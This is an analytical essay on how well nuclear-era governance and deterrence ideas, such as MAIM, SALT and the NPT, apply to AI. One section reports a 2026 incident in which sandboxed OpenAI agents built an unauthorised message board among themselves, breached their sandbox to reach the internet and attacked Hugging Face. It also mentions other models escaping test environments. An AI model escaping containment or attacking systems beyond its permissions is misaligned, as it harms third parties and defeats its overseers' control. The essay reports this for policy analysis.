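Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because attacking a project is much easier than protecting it. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, raise the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. They conclude that the superpowers don't need a treaty as long as they all recognise how vulnerable their projects are.

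A large AI project is probably vulnerable to sabotage, but that doesn't mean anyone feels deterred. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in June 2026 that the only constraints on the AI race were financial and physical, and he did not list fear of sabotage. Defenders of MAIM could answer that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, or that sabotage has happened in secret. Either could be true, but both replies make it very hard to check whether MAIM is already in force.

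### Does MAIM meet the same conditions?

Nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Under MAIM, the saboteur strikes first, so deterrence depends on whether rivals can stop a project before it succeeds. If they fail, the winner's AI might leave them unable to respond at all.

A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas under MAIM it mostly loses a training run and some equipment, and it can try again. Suppose rivals can disable 90% of serious attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is

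**1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%**

Rivals can raise the price by moving up the ladder, but that makes war more likely.

Recognising an attack also works differently. Nuclear powers look for missiles, which are hard to mistake for anything else when the sensors work. Under MAIM, a government has to recognise that a rival is close to superintelligence, which requires knowing about research results and plans inside companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy at most AI companies, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. But stolen messages would show only what the developers believed, and developers often misjudge what a model will be able to do.

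The victim may not recognise sabotage either. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it makes sabotage easier to hide. But a country that blames its own engineers for a failed run learns nothing about its rivals' determination, and it could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want every country's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. Particular operations can still be secret, but secret sabotage deters less than visible sabotage.

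The mildest threats under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation under mutual assured destruction (MAD). Governments already spy and hack, so a threat to do more of it is easy to believe. A threat to fire missiles at a data centre in the United States or China is much less believable, because either country could respond with nuclear weapons.

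### When sabotage looks worthwhile

A government that is thinking about sabotage has to compare its cost with the loss it expects if it does nothing. It gains by attacking when

**C < s × q × L**

where

- C is the expected cost of the attack, including the other side's response;
- s is the chance that the attack really prevents the loss, instead of postponing it;
- q is the chance that the project, if left alone, would give the rival dominance or escape its control;
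- L is the loss if that happens.

Suppose L is 100 and a nuclear war would also bring a loss of 100. Covert sabotage brings a loss of 1 and works 30% of the time. A missile strike works 90% of the time but has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, so its expected loss is at least 10.

| | Cost | Expected benefit if q is 10% | Expected benefit if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 3 | 6 |
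| Missile strike | 10 | 9 | 18 |

When q is 10%, covert sabotage is worthwhile and a missile strike isn't, but when q is 20%, the strike is the better choice. A government could therefore switch from sabotage to a missile strike after a fairly small change in how close it thinks its rival is to superintelligence.

Nobody knows how likely an AI project is to produce superintelligence, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on one government guessing what another believes about those odds. If a government thinks superintelligence is decades away, it won't attack, so its rival has nothing to fear. Another government may take an AI company's boasts literally and attack a project that was never going to succeed.

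### Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes

MAIM is meant to stop a country from acquiring a capability, so attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent than MAD, which deters countries from using weapons they already have. Hendrycks and colleagues mention several such attacks, although they named their idea after MAD.

In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell usually argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb, which is slightly different from the preventive nuclear strikes he is said to have proposed. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and in 1963 they sounded out the Soviet government about acting together. The Soviets showed no interest, the United States left the Chinese sites alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

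In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq then put much more effort into secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War. Historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

The closest precedent for MAIM's covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel. It made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while reporting normal operation. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Bombing in June 2025 did not end the dispute either. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again in 2026, and Ferguson describes how Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, with threats and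 a few drone attacks. That November, Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

This record is less comforting than that of MAD. Sabotage and bombing have usually delayed weapons programmes, and sometimes pushed the work into hiding. The targets were also countries that had no nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has bombed another's weapons programme, though the United States considered bombing China's, as did the Soviet Union in 1969. An American or Chinese missile strike on the other's data centres would break that pattern, while sabotage by hackers would not. Hacking is therefore the more plausible part of MAIM, but Stuxnet suggests that it may only cause a delay.

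### No clear line to defend

A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI projects become dangerous gradually. A developer can hand a little more of its research to AI each month without taking any single step that seems to justify a war. Rivals might keep putting off their response until it was too late, or attack a project that its owners thought was clearly permitted.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI powers should make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, as nuclear rivals did, and should distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. They expect the threat of sabotage to make this distinction easier, because a country that doesn't want its data centres attacked has a reason to let others inspect them. They also suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting. An AI could read a company's code on site and report only whether the company was building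 a forbidden model, protecting its trade secrets.

These measures would help, but someone still has to define what counts as a destabilising project and would therefore trigger the ladder of responses. If governments could agree on a definition and on inspections, they would already have most of a treaty, and much of MAIM's appeal is that it works without one.

### Hidden and dispersed projects

Saboteurs need to know where a project is. The largest data centres are easy to see from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they say a secret superintelligence project would be impractical. They concede that inspections might have to replace satellite observation in the far future, if AI development needs fewer chips or becomes less centralised. This may happen sooner than they suggest, given how quickly developers have reduced the computation they need. Destroying a data centre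 also leaves intact any copies of the model weights stored elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to promise not to fortify their data centres, an idea they take from mutual assured destruction (MAD). In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable. The parallel is imperfect because Hendrycks and colleagues also want model weights well protected from terrorists and criminals, and a company can't easily secure its network against thieves while leaving it open to sabotage by Chinese intelligence.

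### The pressure to strike early

MAD is fairly stable because both sides can wait. A country with missiles safe at sea loses little by holding back, even for a decade. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and nobody knows when that will be. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a country may be tempted to act "before their window closes".

They would reduce the danger by improving cyberattacks, so that governments can try those before missiles, and by building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that countries will use the time to agree on ways to verify each other's work. Better cyberattacks and remote data centres would make an attack less bloody, but a government would then have less to lose by attacking, and by the inequality above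 it would attack sooner.

Ferguson thinks Xi could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC. China might be able to do this without invading, by collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to stop it. Ferguson believes this crisis is much closer than most experts assume. He has no direct evidence of Xi's intentions, so his timing is a guess, but the example shows that a rival may respond to an American lead in ways that don't involve data centres.

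### What the Cold War agreements limited

The superpowers relied on agreements as well as deterrence. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers in May 1972. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers for long-range missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. It didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides kept adding warheads.

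A second agreement, SALT II, followed in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments mostly kept to its limits for several years.

SALT was modest, but it had features an AI agreement would need. Each side could count the other's launchers from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. Extra weapons had also become worth little to either side. Large data centres are fairly easy to count, but further gains in AI capability may never lose their value as extra weapons did.

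### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson wants the United States and China to move quickly to détente, the easing of tension that accompanied SALT. He compares 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave early access to more than 50 large organisations and expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months.

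Ferguson says the Soviet Union put off arms control talks until it had caught up. He thinks China should instead negotiate now, because being behind makes it vulnerable to an American attack. He thinks the United States should also want a deal, because it can't afford an unlimited race. Since 2024 it has spent more on interest than on defence, and the war with Iran used up weapons that will take many months to replace. He proposes that the two countries use their shared dominance in AI to keep models like Mythos away from everyone else, as the non-proliferation system does with nuclear weapons. American companies would also have to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

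Ferguson makes a better case for talking than for expecting a deal. The Soviet Union was the weaker side in 1946, as China is now, and it chose to build a bomb rather than negotiate. China might also try to catch up first. The United States has a reason to refuse as well, since Ferguson himself quotes Anthropic's hope that it can "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. His proposal to keep powerful models from third countries is more realistic, because neither superpower would have to give up its own models.

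### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Three months after Ferguson's paper, the two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit in September, both announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". Trump prefers that term for AI, so its use doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

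The channel resembles the hotline and the 1971 agreement on accidents much more than SALT, since it sets no limits. It could be useful if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, was still describing a direct channel as a goal of the talks, along with shared methods for testing advanced models.

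Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account says only that AI should stay under human control and mentions no military limits. The same article points out that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding.

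Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be sensible, because the two countries could adopt similar release rules without either giving up a lead. Such rules would do less to address the danger that motivates MAIM, since a country could use a superintelligence against its rivals without releasing it.

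## Differences that affect the whole comparison

Most critics of the nuclear analogy object to it as a whole rather than treaty by treaty. They argue that AI and nuclear technology are so different that lessons from one will mislead people about the other. Some of their objections are strong, but none undermines every use of the comparison. An objection that defeats the case for an AI version of the NPT may not weaken the case for licensing developers.

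### A technology with many uses

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American security scholars, argue in a 2025 article in AI Frontiers that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and weapons are by far the most important use governments have found for splitting the atom. AI is useful in nearly every industry, and many of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, aren't weapons. Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the worry that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. But they point out that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build one, and governments don't regulate degrees the way they regulate weapons.

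Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep their nuclear programs peaceful. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

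They draw the line between civilian and military nuclear technology too sharply when they say that bomb-grade uranium and plutonium extraction have no peaceful purpose. Some research reactors have run on bomb-grade uranium, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to reuse in power stations. The limits of nuclear technology are also much clearer now than they once were. Röhrlich notes that its future looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's does to policymakers today. In 1954, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that his audience's children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". When governments set up the IAEA three years later, many people expected nuclear technology to transform the economy.

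Chakravorti (2026), in Foreign Policy, prefers the nuclear comparison to the usual ones with electrification and the Industrial Revolution. He sees similar systemic risks, a similar need for coordination, and similar early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. But investors also speculated heavily on railways, so market speculation isn't specific to nuclear weapons.

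A better reply to the critics is that electricity is also a general-purpose technology, yet governments license the reactors that generate some of it. Similarly, most nuclear-style proposals for AI cover only frontier models or very large training runs. Horowitz and Kahn answer that controls on the frontier will miss most of what matters if free models slightly behind it are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. They are probably right about crime and ordinary military work, but their argument applies much less to the danger of superintelligence, which would presumably come from the most capable systems first.

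The breadth of AI weakens proposals modelled on the NPT the most, because a country that renounced advanced AI would give up far more than a weapon. This breadth also makes "arms race" a poor name for the competition. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree, although they accept there could be an arms race in military AI.

Horowitz and Kahn make a good case against non-proliferation as a model for governing AI, but it does little harm to the idea that developers should have to prove their systems safe. They would rather learn from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Yet the FDA makes a company show that a new drug is safe and effective before anyone can sell it. This amounts to affirmative safety, so their own examples support strict licensing.

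### Private companies as builders

Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. They conclude that even harsh government restrictions would leave the chips, talent and know-how in the private sector, which would have a strong incentive to find loopholes.

Gibbons is more concerned about who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which worries many Americans. But voters chose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can start to remove him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. The head of an AI company who decides to release a powerful model was not elected and answers to investors. Gibbons acknowledges that the harm from releasing a model, unlike the harm from launching a missile, comes later, from what people do with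 it. She still thinks the possible damage is large enough to justify outside checks on the decision.

Private companies also helped make nuclear weapons. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and was the only customer, so DuPont had nothing to sell to anyone else.

The government is also not always the more cautious party. Gibbons describes how Anthropic lost a contract with the Department of Defense because it held out for tighter limits than the department wanted on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts have found unlawful.

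Private ownership of AI causes the most trouble for plans based on the Baruch Plan or the Cold War arms treaties, in which governments bargained over things they already owned. It is much less of a problem for plans based on reactor regulation, since private companies own most American reactors. Klyman and Piliero also suggest copying the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to restrain their own developers.

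LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Putting domestic governance first makes sense at least for AI, because a government can't credibly promise a rival that it will restrain companies it has little power over.

### Value that grows by degrees

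A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest bomb greatly changes how others treat its owner. The value of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity depends instead on how good they are and how well people use them, and Horowitz and Kahn think the same is true of AI. Klyman and Piliero, like Zaidi and Dafoe, add that the advantages of AI don't level off the way those of warheads do.

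Put together, these two observations describe different parts of the same curve:

| | The first one | Each improvement or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Changes a country's position at once | Worth less and less |
| AI so far | Worth somewhat more than what came before | Still worth having |
| Superintelligence, if it gave a lasting lead | Could change a country's position at once | Unknown |

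Non-proliferation relies on the jump in value that comes with a state's first bomb, because it gives inspectors a definite event to prevent. In Cold War arms control, both superpowers could stop building without much loss because further bombs added little value. If AI has neither feature, both approaches would be hard to apply to it.

Horowitz and Kahn somewhat exaggerate the jump in power that comes with a first bomb. North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced less than a kiloton, compared with 20 for Trinity, and a bomb is of limited use until its owner can deliver it. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan while only the United States had the bomb. Still, a country with a few working bombs is much safer from attack than one that almost has them, as Iran found when it was attacked in 2025.

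They also concede that superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept, might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage. This concession is large because many of the people who borrow most heavily from nuclear strategy write about superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, already assume that superintelligence would be decisive. If they're wrong, MAIM has little purpose, but the gradual value of today's AI doesn't prove them wrong.

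The objection is stronger against people who use nuclear language about current products. Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but chip sales would only somewhat strengthen an existing AI industry, while nuclear weapons can transform a country's position overnight.

### Systems that act without orders

A nuclear warhead stays where it is until somebody moves or launches it. Its guards worry about thieves, accidents and disobedient officers, but not about what the warhead itself might do. Gibbons thinks advanced AI will be much harder to keep under control, and her main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

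OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, and given them a task that its designers thought was impossible. The agents turned a shared store of files into an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and split into teams. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help with the task. Gibbons writes that OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents. METR, which investigated the incident, put the number at about 1,200 and found that about 700 had joined the attack.

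There were other such cases. A Foreign Affairs essay from September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, mentions reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their advanced models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission.

The OpenAI agents attacked a company, though nobody had told them to. They were working on a task people had given them, and nothing in Gibbons's account suggests they had any other aim. Whether these systems have aims of their own is debatable, but a security system has to deal with what they do either way.

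This difference weakens several ideas borrowed from nuclear governance. Inspectors counting plutonium can assume that it won't help a thief or behave differently while they are watching. Reactor engineers can assume that a faulty pump won't work around the backup pump. Deterrence assumes that weapons are used only when leaders order it. If AI agents from one country attack a company in another without anyone ordering it, the victim's government may retaliate against people whose only mistake was running a bad test.

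The fear of atmospheric ignition is a somewhat closer parallel to advanced AI, because the Manhattan Project physicists also worried about a process that would continue by itself once started. The parallel is still loose, because a fire in the air would not have adapted to precautions the way an advanced AI might.

Some Cold War measures against accidents now look more useful. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. Under it, the American and Soviet navies had to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero would have countries give similar notice of dangerous AI incidents and large training runs. They also point to permissive action links, coded locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, has called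 for an AI equivalent that a country would want its competitors to have.

An AI version of the permissive action link, the lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, may be hard to share. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI lock would also have to resist the system inside it, whereas a permissive action link only has to keep people out.

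### No AI Hiroshima

After August 1945, the public knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that no comparable event has turned fear of AI into political action. The escapes that the laboratories reported alarmed Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage. According to the essay, they are unlikely to create enough lasting pressure for a permanent system of oversight.

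Hiroshima proved that the bomb was dangerous, but governments still disagreed about what to do, and nuclear control came slowly. The Baruch Plan had effectively failed by early 1947. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the bombing, and the NPT took effect almost 25 years after it. The Cuban missile crisis, which fell between the two, killed very few people but frightened both superpowers into setting up a hotline within a year. An AI disaster might likewise lead to a decade of argument instead of a treaty.

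Governments have also sometimes acted before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit when no country had stationed any there. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, and Klyman and Piliero propose a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. These precedents are modest. A promise about hacking is easy to break, and bombs in orbit offered few military advantages over missiles on the ground, so governments gave up much less by banning them than they would by giving up more capable AI.

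Other critics think people are waiting for the wrong kind of disaster. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear war, because they think this risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. They prefer to compare AI with a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war, and argue that AI is already disrupting society through disinformation, polarisation and fake media.

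A nuclear winter would still begin with a nuclear war, but the harms Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe have no such starting point. Their comparison is also a poor fit for a sudden loss of control. But if AI does its damage gradually, people who are waiting to act until an event like Hiroshima changes everyone's mind may wait indefinitely.

The lack of a shared fear mostly weakens predictions drawn from the nuclear comparison. People who expect the United States and China to cooperate on AI because the superpowers cooperated on nuclear weapons are assuming a level of agreement that doesn't exist yet. This difference doesn't affect whether chips are easy to count or whether a safety case is a good idea.

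### How much of the nuclear record was luck

The Foreign Affairs essay also argues that the analogy gives nuclear governance too much credit, because pressure from the superpowers, or the cost of a bomb, often did more than international institutions to stop countries from building one. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes after the United States offered protection and access to markets, and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course when they became democracies. China and France didn't join the NPT until 1992.

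Some of these examples are less clear than the essay suggests. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material, so an institution played a part there too. The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq responded to the 1981 raid by putting more effort into secret enrichment. Still, the treaty did have powerful help that an AI treaty might not get.

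The essay is strongest on the Cuban missile crisis. American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. Digi24 takes its headline from the warning that "luck can run out".

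A simple calculation shows how little comfort the record offers. If the chance of nuclear war were the same p every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be

**(1 − p)⁸¹**

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be 44%. At 2% a year the chance would be 19%, and at 10% it would be only about 0.02%. So the record is good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but it can't show that the risk was below 1%. At 1% a year, a nuclear war some time in the next 81 years would be slightly more likely than not.

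The near misses in nuclear history weaken the argument that the world managed nuclear weapons and can manage AI in the same way. They especially weaken the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is named after mutual assured destruction and draws much of its appeal from the success of nuclear deterrence. They strengthen arguments that use nuclear history as a warning, because those arguments are about near misses.

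A new technology can still present governments with old problems. Any treaty on AI will have to specify who may inspect what and what happens after a violation, and negotiators would be foolish to ignore how earlier treaties dealt with these questions. The essay goes too far in concluding that AI is unlike any earlier technology and therefore needs a unique system of governance.

### When a nuclear model would fit

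Vermeer more usefully asks what AI would have to be like for a nuclear model to suit it. He compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that AI would have to be dangerous, require substantial resources and depend on physical assets that others can monitor.

AI with minimal risks could have light rules like those of the internet. His model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible is genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the following year. He is wary of encryption as a model. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption for years, and the software spread anyway.

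He calls the nuclear model's record mixed and thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced important parts of the inspection system.

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it takes substantial resources to train a frontier model but not to run a copy.

The critics disagree about whether AI depends on anything physical that governments can control. Klyman and Piliero treat chips as the one important similarity to nuclear weapons, because the supply is finite and nobody can build an advanced model without them. They estimate that the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. Horowitz and Kahn see no real equivalent of plutonium in AI. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. They expect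 export controls only to gain time, because of smuggling and Chinese competition, and the country that imposes the controls has to decide how to use that time.

These positions are closer than they look. Klyman and Piliero also think it will be nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading once somebody has built it. Both pairs could accept that governments can use chips to restrict the most expensive training for some years, and that this control will weaken.

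Different kinds of AI may fit different governance models at the same time. The largest training runs fit Vermeer's nuclear model fairly well, while copies of slightly older AI systems look more like genetic engineering. A government may need both sets of rules, and it would have to move each generation of systems from one set to the other as they got cheaper.

### Hatz's defence of the comparison

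Hatz thinks critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology have missed what researchers mostly use the analogy for. In the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses that don't depend on the two being much alike.

One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts, which readers can learn from without believing that AI resembles a bomb. For example, a 2022 model by Stafford and co-authors combines the security dilemma of the nuclear arms race with the economics of patent races. In this model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

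The nuclear analogy can also show people what not to do. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This gives the analogy a little too much credit, because the reason for the failure is usually a fact about AI, such as how easily people can copy it, that researchers could learn without studying nuclear weapons. The nuclear case mainly helps them decide what to check.

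The comparison can also make bold ideas seem respectable. American officials seriously proposed international ownership of uranium in 1946, which makes it harder to dismiss an international monopoly on advanced AI as absurd. But the precedent shows only that governments once discussed such an arrangement. The same history also makes a crash programme to beat China look respectable, and the Manhattan Project, unlike international ownership, was carried out.

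She selected 43 works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, which leaves out anyone who considered the comparison and found nothing to recommend. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the analogy, but it can't show how often the analogy led them to the right answer.

Her defence doesn't cover copying a nuclear institution, and she doesn't claim that it does. She says her three uses don't need "the close similarity that direct policy transfer would demand". Altman, Belfield and Trout do have to show that AI is similar enough, because the IAEA for AI, the treaty and the insurance scheme they propose are all direct transfers to some degree.

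A proposal modeled on a nuclear institution only has to show that AI resembles nuclear technology in the features that make the institution work. Trout's scheme needs an identifiable operator that could cause more damage than it can pay for. Private AI companies are such operators, so a difference that undermines the Baruch Plan does not undermine his proposal. An agency like the IAEA needs something to count and governments that will act on what it finds. For now it could count chips, but nothing about AI makes it easier to get governments to act than it was with North Korea. A treaty like the NPT needs most countries to go without the technology, and AI's wide range of uses makes that much harder to achieve.
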